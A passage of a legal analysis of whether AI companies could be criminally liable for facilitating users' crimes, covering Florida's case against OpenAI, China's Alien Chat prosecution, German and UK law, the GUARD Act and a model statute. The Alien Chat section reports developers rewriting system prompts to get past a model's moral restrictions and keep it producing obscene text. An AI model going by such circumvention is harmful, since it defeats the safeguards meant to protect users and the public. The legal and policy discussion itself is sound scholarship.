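Florida has no general facilitation offence, so Uthmeier is relying on the state's aiding-and-abetting law, which applies once somebody has committed or attempted the crime. Florida's courts also require proof that the helper intended the crime to happen, and nothing made public suggests anybody at OpenAI wanted a shooting. That difficulty may be one reason Uthmeier has since proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot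 crimes*).

The prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten others, users who threaten themselves, and cooperation with the police, including when to report a possible crime. The subpoena covered every version in force from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, a year after the shooting. The prosecutors also asked for the company's public statements about the shooting, charts of its leadership, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting.

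Those documents would show what staff were supposed to do about a violent user and who supervised those staff, but not whether anyone had looked at Ikner's account. To find that out, prosecutors would need the history of any flags on the account and a log of the employees who opened it. Neither is on the published list, but prosecutors already had the conversations and may have obtained these records separately too.

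### Florida's civil suit and OpenAI's defence

Florida also filed a civil case against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The state accuses the company of spurring young people to crime and violence. The case was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon for part of the summer (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026) and returned to state court in September.

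WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked the court in Highlands County for an injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state also wants the court to declare Altman and ChatGPT a public nuisance (Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). Consumer-protection and nuisance claims are attractive to Florida because neither requires proof that anyone at the company suspected Ikner.

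OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three other suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises two of its arguments: a chatbot isn't liable when somebody uses factual information for a crime, and ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. The second argument wouldn't help against a facilitation charge, because the drafters of New York's law thought a service, such as a telephone line, could be the means of a crime.

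By early December 2026 Florida had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI, and there was no reported ruling on the injunction.

### How a New York charge would fare

If New York's statute applied to these facts, the felony would be the easiest element to prove, and an acquittal of Ikner because of insanity would not change that. The delay to his trial could still cause problems. He knows which of ChatGPT's answers he used, if any, but his lawyers are unlikely to let him discuss them while he faces a possible death sentence. The time limit for charging the misdemeanour would expire in April 2027, two months before his trial is due to start, though prosecutors could bring a charge of facilitating murder later.

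Whether ChatGPT provided means or opportunity depends on what it told him. The gun came from his family, but an answer about how to operate it, or where to find a crowd, could still be a means if he already intended an attack when he received it. A conversation about famous shootings would be much harder to call a means.

Prosecutors would then have to connect an answer to something the gunman did. If he had asked when the student union was busiest and arrived at that hour, jurors could reasonably conclude that the answer aided him. But if he was a student who ate there every day, the defence would reply that he already knew when it was busiest.

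OpenAI's public defence would help it less than one might expect on these two elements. Facilitation doesn't require encouragement, so it doesn't matter that ChatGPT gave none. It also doesn't help OpenAI that the responses were factual, since accurate information is usually more useful to an offender than false information. The company's best argument is that the facts were easy to find, though that would probably carry less weight in New York than in North Dakota.

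The charge would probably fail on the belief element, which requires that somebody at OpenAI thought, while the model was still helping, that this user probably intended a crime. Neither Uthmeier's announcement nor Waters's statement mentions any employee who read the conversations before the shooting. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, about a dozen employees had reviewed the attacker's first account. Waters said that OpenAI proactively gave information to the police, but if it did so after the attack, that is not evidence of what anyone believed beforehand.

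The subpoenaed policies can't fill this gap. A manual on violent threats proves that managers expected some users to make them, not that they believed anything about Ikner. The leadership charts would be useful only if prosecutors found that somebody had read his messages. Even then, a charge of facilitating murder would require that this person believed Ikner meant to kill, not just that he meant to take a gun onto campus.

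Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out this element. Suppose Ikner had asked a librarian the same questions without revealing his plan. The librarian would not be guilty of murder or facilitation, even if every answer had helped him. If Ikner had revealed the plan and the librarian had kept answering, New York could charge the librarian with facilitation, though Florida would still struggle to prove murder. The comparison therefore works only if the messages made Ikner's purpose fairly plain. Even then, ChatGPT is not a person whose belief counts under New York law.

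### Alien Chat's system prompts

Alien Chat was a Chinese app that offered young people intimate conversation with AI characters. The evidence of what its developers expected is much better than anything yet public about OpenAI. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in a Nanjing newspaper, sets out the trial court's findings. The developers connected the app to a language model from outside China in 2023. They then wrote and revised its system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to get past the model's moral restrictions so that it could keep producing obscene text.

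The app attracted users by ranking popular characters and rewarding their creators. It had about 116,000 registered users, of whom about 24,000 paid, and it collected more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Police examined 12,495 chat passages from a random sample of 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them (29 per cent) as obscene.

Those passages came from 141 of the 150 users in the sample (94 per cent). In the Winny case, Japanese judges used the share of pirated files as a rough guide to the share of people who infringed. The same method would have greatly underestimated the share of users with obscene passages here, since fewer than a third of the passages were obscene. The sample left out the roughly 92,000 people who didn't pay, who may have used the app differently.

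Police arrested the two defendants in April 2024 after a complaint from users, and the service closed. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted them of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. In its final judgment on their appeal, on 3 December 2026, the city's No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the sentences but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene material (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News).

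The authorities had disagreed about the right offence from the start. Police detained one of the men for producing obscene material while investigating the app for illegal use of information networks. Prosecutors then charged the pair with disseminating obscene material, the trial court convicted them of producing it, and the appeal court settled on both. A defence lawyer told 刘 that the appeal judges had adjourned the first hearing, in January 2026, partly to consider whether independent experts should explain the technology.

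All these charges treated the developers as offenders in their own right. A New York facilitation charge requires that someone else committed a felony, and probably no one did. An adult in New York who privately exchanges sexual messages with a chatbot generally commits no crime, so the charge would fail there regardless of how much the developers knew about their customers.

The system prompts would be very useful evidence if the customers had been committing felonies. Suppose the developers had instructed the model to pose as a bank and collect passwords, and 141 of 150 sampled customers (94 per cent) had used it for that. The instructions would show that the developers expected the typical customer to commit fraud, so they could not easily claim to have expected only a few criminals. The developers also wrote the instructions before the crimes, so a court would not have to interpret an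 ambiguous conversation with hindsight. The 94 per cent figure would be weaker evidence of what the developers believed, because the police calculated it later and the developers may never have known it.

The developers' instructions to the model would not alone prove that their work aided anyone, because the model might have produced the same text without them. Experts could test this by running the same users' messages through the model with and without the instructions, if that version of the model were still available. If the model produced the phishing letters only with the instructions, prosecutors would have good evidence of aid. They will rarely have such evidence against the provider of a general-purpose assistant, because the provider is more likely to have instructed it to refuse.

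### German law and image models

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., January 2026) considers who would be guilty if somebody used an image model to make child sexual abuse material. Two computer scientists wrote realistic scenarios, and two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately applied the German Criminal Code to them. The computer scientists compared the answers, and the group discussed its disagreements until it resolved them.

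In the baseline scenario, a person in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately uses it to make a realistic abuse image on their own computer. The developer built in state-of-the-art safeguards but has no contact with the model after the download, and the terms of use don't mention such images. The researchers varied eleven main features, including the model's stated purpose, how the developer released it, how well the provider moderated content and whether the provider stored or sold users' images.

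The user is the main offender in each case. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user, but only if they at least foresaw that the crime might happen and accepted it. In Germany, only individuals can commit crimes, so a company's legal representative would face the charge, and the court would not need New York's rules about which employee's belief counts as the company's.

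Good safeguards lowered the risk of liability most clearly. If they reduce misuse to a level still acceptable under criminal law, a conviction for aiding is unlikely. Poor or missing safeguards may indicate that the provider knowingly accepted the risk of misuse. Safeguards are judged by the state of the art when the user gets access, which is at each request for a hosted model and at the download for a published one. A developer could therefore publish a well-protected model in 2024 and fall below the standard when somebody downloads the same file in 2026.

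Listing nudity among a model's purposes can help to prove intent, and advertising the model for making abuse images would make the intent clear. If another company has modified the model, the risk of liability falls mainly on whoever modified it last. A provider that knowingly sells users' histories containing illegal images could itself be guilty of distributing them, as a main offender.

A provider that hosts its model may learn about illegal use, but it can also update its safeguards or close the service. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosting because it gives the provider this control. They add that a provider is not automatically guilty of storing a user's illegal images if it didn't know about them and removes them promptly once it finds out.

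Keeping servers outside Germany does not protect a provider, because German law can reach these offences wherever they happen. Nor does a ban in the terms of use, which the researchers think may even be evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. They are right about foresight, but a provider that forbids abuse images, blocks most requests for them and closes the accounts of people who persist has hardly accepted the risk. The ban is more damaging to the provider if it was never enforced.

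The researchers may also overstate the danger for ordinary businesses. If a German court applied the Federal Court of Justice's rule on neutral help to the release of a general-purpose model, the developer in the baseline scenario would be even safer. The study gives the agreed view of four lawyers, not a court ruling, and a different prosecutor or judge might disagree.

Prosecution is still plausible. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of internet provider CompuServe's German branch a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached child abuse material through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction. The researchers knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider, although the Alien Chat appeal was under way in Shanghai at the time.

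### The same image model in New York

New York's statute would treat the baseline developer differently. Assuming that making the image is a felony there, the model clearly provides the means, because it produces the illegal image itself. Timing might be a problem if the user downloaded the model for an innocent purpose and formed the plan later. The charge would still fail on the belief element, because the developer never learns that this user exists.

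Weaker safeguards could persuade a German court that the developer had accepted the risk, but they would not change the result in New York, where they would show only that the developer was careless about its users in general. The terms of use would not help prosecutors much either, because a standard ban addressed to everyone is not evidence that the developer believed a particular user probably intended a crime.

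The result could be different if the provider hosts the model. If an employee saw that a particular customer kept requesting abuse images, and left the account open while the model continued to make them, New York's belief requirement would be met even if the company had the best filters available. The filters might have kept the number of such customers low, but they would not be a defence to helping this one.

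| New York element | Florida State University | Alien Chat | German baseline scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person helped already intends a crime | Probably, for answers given once he had a plan | Probably not. Private sexual chat is generally lawful in New York | Yes, if the user had the plan when downloading |
| Means or opportunity | Depends on what ChatGPT told him | No crime for which the app was a means | Yes. The model makes the image |
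| The help in fact aids a felony | Murders took place, but prosecutors must link one to an answer | No felony by the users | Yes, assuming that making the image is a felony |
| Believing it probable | No public evidence that any employee suspected him | The prompts show what the developers expected of users, but not that they expected a felony | No. The developer knows nothing about this user |
| Belief that counts against the company | An employee's for the misdemeanour; a senior manager's involvement for facilitating murder | The developers' own, if they had believed a crime probable | None to attribute |
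| Likely result | Fails on belief, on the facts now public | Fails because there is no felony to facilitate | Fails on belief, though a hosted model could lead to a different result |

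## Whether to write a facilitation offence for AI, and how

OpenAI would probably not be convicted of facilitation under New York law over the Florida State University shooting, because there is no public evidence that anyone at the company suspected the gunman. A legislature that wrote a new offence for AI providers would have to decide how far to relax New York's belief requirement, which protects careful companies as well as careless ones.

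### Florida's plan has no mental element yet

On 8 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a plan that would make companies liable if they own, control or distribute an AI product that "participates in a crime", according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The plan mainly targets companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings.

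Uthmeier's office did not release a bill or specify what a company must have known or intended to be liable, as The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) noted. If the final text requires intent, prosecutors will gain new penalties but will have to prove much the same thing as under Florida's existing complicity law. If it requires no state of mind, a company could be guilty because its model gave a truthful answer to a user no one at the company had heard of.

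News reports also differ on what the chatbot must do. CBS News uses both "participates" and "aid or abet", while WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026) refers to chatbots "facilitating crimes". Aiding and abetting in Florida requires intent and facilitation in New York requires a belief, but "participates" implies neither. Espy reports that Uthmeier said the law would focus on the actions and words of AI systems. That sounds closer to Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's software like an employee than to New York's requirement that a person held a belief.

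For open-weight models, the word "distributes" could matter most. A website that hosts thousands of downloadable models distributes all of them. The developer of one of those models controlled its design and training but has no say in how strangers deploy it, so it is unclear whether the developer has "practical control".

### The GUARD Act punishes chatbots that solicit harm

The federal GUARD Act is much further along. The committee's version (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026) would make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-harm, imminent unlawful violence or homicide. A parallel offence covers sexual material.

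The recklessness here concerns how the chatbot behaves, not what any user intends, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that any employee knew of the child. It could be enough that managers released the chatbot after reading test results in which it urged simulated teenagers to hurt themselves. But the chatbot must do the urging, so the Act would not cover much of the help that facilitation laws address. For example, if a boy of 15 has already decided to attack his school and asks when the canteen is fullest, a factual answer is not solicitation.

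The committee also narrowed the bill. The original covered designing and developing a chatbot, and for the sexual offence it was enough that the chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Almost any general-purpose chatbot poses some risk, so a company's own honest risk measurements would have proved the case against it. A House draft from April 2026, which Representative Blake Moore's office published as the *GUARD Act* (2026), kept that wording.

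Both versions set the fine per offence, but neither defines what counts as one offence. If releasing the chatbot is a single offence, the Senate committee's maximum fine of $250,000 is trivial for a large company. If each child counts as a separate offence, the maximum for 1,000 children would be $250 million.

It is also unclear whether the Act would apply to someone who publishes only a model's weights. The Act defines a chatbot as a "service or software application" that responds to open-ended input, and weights can't respond to input until somebody runs them. A developer that released the weights together with a chat program would have a weaker argument that the Act doesn't apply.

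### The UK looks at what the tool is for

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a downloadable model and a website that runs one. It does not depend on what a provider believed about its users.

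A general-purpose image model is probably not "made or adapted for" abuse images just because somebody can misuse it. A person who further trains an open-weight model on abuse images has adapted it, and that person is guilty, not the original developer. The difficult case is a developer who strips the safety filters from a general model and advertises it as uncensored. A court would have to decide whether the developer adapted the model for making abuse images or for avoiding restrictions in general.

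A person charged with possessing or supplying such a generator has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This is much harsher than New York's rule, because the defendant carries the burden of proof and an honest but careless supplier can be guilty. Companies that store other people's files are not guilty if they did not know about the generator and remove it promptly once they find out. That exemption would suit websites that host open-weight models.

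Section 77, by contrast, covers people who provide or moderate any internet service, and requires an intention to facilitate child sexual exploitation. Parliament required proof of intention where the service could be entirely ordinary, and was much stricter about products made for the crime. The older offence of supplying hacking tools, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, is somewhere between the two.

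| Law or proposal | State of mind | Must a crime follow? | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida plan | Not specified | Apparently, since the product must participate in one | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension of business | No bill text as of September 2026. Next regular session in March 2027 |
| GUARD Act, Senate committee text | Knowledge or recklessness about the chatbot's behaviour | No | $250,000 per offence | Approved unanimously in committee on 30 April 2026. No report of a vote by the full Senate by early December |
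| UK section 72, abuse-image generators | Possession or supply: defendant must prove no knowledge and no cause to suspect | No | 5 years in prison | Law since 29 April 2026, but not in force as of late August |
| UK section 77, online facilitation | Intention to facilitate child sexual exploitation or abuse | No | 10 years in prison | The same |

According to the law firm DWF's guide *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only some of the Act's provisions took effect in June. Another part of the Act covers "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. In October the Home Office published police guidance on that part, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

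### The case for a new offence

Uthmeier argues that AI companies should answer for the crimes their chatbots help with because, as he told reporters, they "design, they control, and they significantly profit from" the chatbots. On this view, a company can treat a civil settlement as a business expense, but it can't easily budget for the damage from a conviction, and a manager who might go to prison will think harder about keeping a dangerous customer.

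A facilitation offence would most plausibly deter a company that has already singled out a user and can avoid the crime by closing that account. The effect is less certain if the company would have to make its whole model safer, because its managers may not know which precautions would have been enough until a jury decides.

A second argument for a facilitation offence is that it would describe the crime more accurately. The murder charge that Uthmeier imagined for ChatGPT would be as a principal in the first degree, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, which is the gunman's own crime. Jurors who thought a manager had behaved appallingly might still refuse to call the manager a murderer, and under Florida's law they would be right to refuse if the manager hadn't wanted anyone to die. A facilitation charge would accuse the manager of helping a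 man who was probably planning to kill and not caring enough to stop helping. Denzer made the same argument in the 1960s about the indifferent gun dealer.

### Which crimes, and what state of mind

New York's offence covers every felony, but an AI offence would be better limited to a short list of crimes. The list might contain murder, terrorism, attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and child sexual abuse. If the offence also covered every fraud, a company that feared prosecution would have to inspect a great deal of ordinary correspondence, because models write many business letters and a fraudster's letter can look exactly like an honest one. A short list matters even more to developers of open-weight models, who can test a model before release for a few dangerous abilities but not for every crime in the penal code.

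The choice of mental element would have large practical effects. In the earlier example of conversations about poisons, a reviewer who correctly saw a 32 per cent chance of a crime and left the account open would risk liability only under a recklessness standard. New York's standard seems about right for a hosted model, because a manager who was 80 per cent sure of a crime would escape liability under a knowledge standard, while a reviewer who thought the user was probably a novelist would risk it under a recklessness standard.

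Recklessness would be a very open-ended standard for developers who publish model weights. A developer always knows there is some risk that somebody will misuse the model, so guilt would depend on whether publishing it was justified. A jury would have to weigh the benefits of open models to science and business against a recent mass killing.

### An identified user or a class of users

An offence that requires the provider to hold a belief about a particular user works reasonably well for hosted models, because the provider can see accounts and close them. It would rarely apply to publishers of weights, since they rarely know who their users are. People who think open-weight models are the greater danger will see this as a serious gap.

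A legislature could create an offence based on classes of users, similar to the Japanese test in the Winny case, which requires misuse to be too common to count as exceptional. The offence would cover a developer who released a model that mostly criminals wanted, but not the developer of a popular general-purpose model that helped one terrorist. The UK's approach of defining the tool has the same limit, but is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate what share of users are criminals.

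### Completion and the amount of help

A legislature that accepts a belief in mere probability should keep some requirement that a crime took place, for the reasons the English and New York laws together illustrate. An attempt could satisfy that requirement, so that police can arrest a would-be poisoner on his way to the reservoir and prosecutors can still charge the company. The requirement would make less practical difference for an open-weight model, because the authorities would seldom learn what somebody had asked it on a private computer until they were investigating a crime.

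The help should also be substantial. For a hosted model, it is better to compare the help with what the offender could have done without any AI model than to follow North Dakota and compare it with what others lawfully offer. For open weights, it is fairer to the publisher to compare the help with what open models already available provide, because withdrawing weights only slightly more capable than those would leave offenders with nearly the same help.

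### The company, its managers and its safeguards

The offence could count only the beliefs of employees whose job is to decide or recommend whether a user keeps access. If only a senior manager's belief counts, companies will leave these decisions to junior staff, but if any employee's belief counts, a company could be guilty because of what someone who never dealt with the user believed. The new UK offences also make directors and managers personally guilty if the company commits the crime with their "consent or connivance", which excludes an executive who merely ran a careless department.

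When a model's weights are published, it is usually clear who decided to release them. That person may be a graduate student or a volunteer with no legal department, and a penalty that a large company could absorb might ruin them.

A defence for reasonable safeguards, similar to section 50 of the English Act, suits an offence that covers risks from users in general. If the offence covers only users the company already suspects, it would be more useful to have a safe harbour, which protects the company from prosecution if it takes specified steps. One step could be to restrict the account promptly after staff become convinced of the danger. An open-weight developer cannot restrict anyone, so its safe harbour would have to depend on testing and precautions before release.

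### Objections and replies

An offence based on belief gives companies a reason not to read users' conversations. In the poison example, a provider that reads its flagged conversations could be prosecuted over each of the roughly 295 users who worry its staff. A competitor that reads nothing faces no such risk, although just as many poisoners use its model. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this, because it would not cover a company that has never read anybody's messages.

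A safe harbour would make it less risky for a company to read conversations, but would not give it an incentive to do so. To create that incentive, the safe harbour would have to offer a further benefit, such as protection from some civil claims. Otherwise, a regulator would have to require companies to review the most serious flags, much as opioid distributors must look for suspicious orders.

The opposite worry is that companies afraid of liability will monitor all their users. Uthmeier has said that the Florida State University gunman's questions should at least have prompted a warning to the police. According to WLRN, the man asked about the busiest time on campus, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Together those questions are alarming, especially in hindsight, but a student journalist could have innocent reasons to ask all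 three.

If the provider in the poison example routinely reported every flagged conversation to the police, it would report more than 100 innocent conversations for each criminal one. If it reported only those that alarmed a reviewer, it would still report about two innocent conversations for each criminal one. Some of the innocent users would be asking because they were afraid of somebody, or of themselves, and would stop asking if they expected the police to visit.

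Heavy fines also encourage companies to refuse lawful requests. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots* reports civil libertarians' fear that the GUARD Act's penalties will make firms "overcorrect" and keep minors away from basic tools. Rough arithmetic supports this fear. A user who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If wrongly serving that user could lead to a $250,000 fine, the company would lose money on average once the chance of a fine exceeded about one in a thousand, and it would be rational to turn away hundreds of innocent people to avoid one offender.

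This argument is stronger against a recklessness standard than against New York's. Under New York's standard, a company commits no crime until someone there believes that a particular user is probably planning a murder, so it has no legal reason to refuse a request when the chance of that is one in a thousand. It might still close every flagged account automatically so that its staff never form such a belief, and a safe harbour for honest human review would reduce that incentive.

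EFF, the digital rights group, objected that the GUARD Act's definition of an "AI companion" would cover general tools like ChatGPT and endanger developers who intend no harm. The committee's text narrows that definition to systems that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. But the crimes in the bill apply to chatbots generally, and the definition of a chatbot is still broad.

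The threat to open publication depends on which offence a legislature writes. An offence limited to helping identified users would hardly affect people who publish model weights, but one that covered helping classes of users could lead cautious developers to stop publishing while people beyond the law's reach carried on. A conviction also couldn't recall copies already released, a problem Volokh had already seen with the contract-killing manual.

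Critics can also object to labelling someone a criminal for a statistical risk. That is a good reason not to convict a careful company that knows only that some users will offend, but it doesn't excuse a manager who saw a particular user's plan.

### Civil liability and regulation

In a civil suit, the court decides whether a company took reasonable care, and a lack of care is often the real complaint. The victim has to show only that negligence was more likely than not, and doesn't have to show that anyone at the company suspected the offender. Any damages go to the people who were hurt. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft that would make such suits against AI developers easier. But victims can sue only after the harm, they may struggle to prove what caused it, and no company could pay for all the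 damage from a pandemic.

Regulators can intervene earlier than prosecutors. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the government to block unsafe models. For open weights, blocking a model before release is far better than prosecution, because a check after release comes too late to change anything. The draft would also override state AI laws, perhaps including whatever Florida passes.

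It is uncertain whether Congress will legislate on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who both sponsor the GUARD Act, have pressed for a vote on a separate bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled no action before the November elections and that President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. State legislatures are more active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, with provisions such as age checks, testing and responses to signs of harm.

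Regulation and civil suits are better suited than criminal law to dealing with a company whose safeguards are too weak. They are less satisfying when a manager has knowingly helped someone likely to commit murder, since a penalty paid by the company may never affect the manager. A narrow facilitation offence is most useful in such cases. Congress would be the best body to enact it, because Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law.

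### A sample clause

An offence for hosted models could read as follows:

1. A provider commits an offence if an employee whose job is to decide or recommend whether users keep access believes that a particular user probably intends a listed crime, and chooses to leave that access in place.
2. The provider is guilty only if its model then gives the user substantial help with a listed crime that the user commits or attempts.
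3. Help may be substantial even if another AI model would have given it.
4. An account can identify a particular user without a name. A belief that some users among many intend crimes is not enough.
5. It is a defence that the provider took prompt and reasonable steps to stop helping the user, or kept the account open because the police asked it to.
6. A senior manager who shares the belief and approves the decision to keep serving the user is also guilty.
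7. The listed crimes are murder, terrorism, the use of biological or chemical weapons, and child sexual abuse.

Suppose a provider's software flags a conversation about hard-to-detect poisons. A reviewer reads it, decides the user is most likely writing a novel, and notes a one-in-three chance of something worse. The account stays open, the model answers more questions, and the user poisons his brother. The provider is not guilty, because nobody at the provider thought a murder was probable. The reviewer's judgement turned out badly, and the family might sue, but the reviewer did not knowingly risk helping a probable killer.

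At another company, the user has named his brother and asked how long a hospital would take to notice the poison. The reviewer recommends closing the account. Her manager agrees that the user will probably poison his brother, but decides to wait until the user's employer, a large customer, has renewed its contract. The next morning the model helps the user hide the poison in a meal, and the police arrest him as he serves it. The company is guilty, and so is the manager if she or he is senior enough. New York's present law might treat this as only a misdemeanour, because attempted murder, unlike murder, is not a class A felony there.

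The clause would not cover a third company that received the same messages but had nobody reading them, or a developer whose published model gave the same advice on the man's own laptop. A legislature that wanted to cover either one would do better to require testing before release and review of serious flags than to broaden the meaning of "believes".
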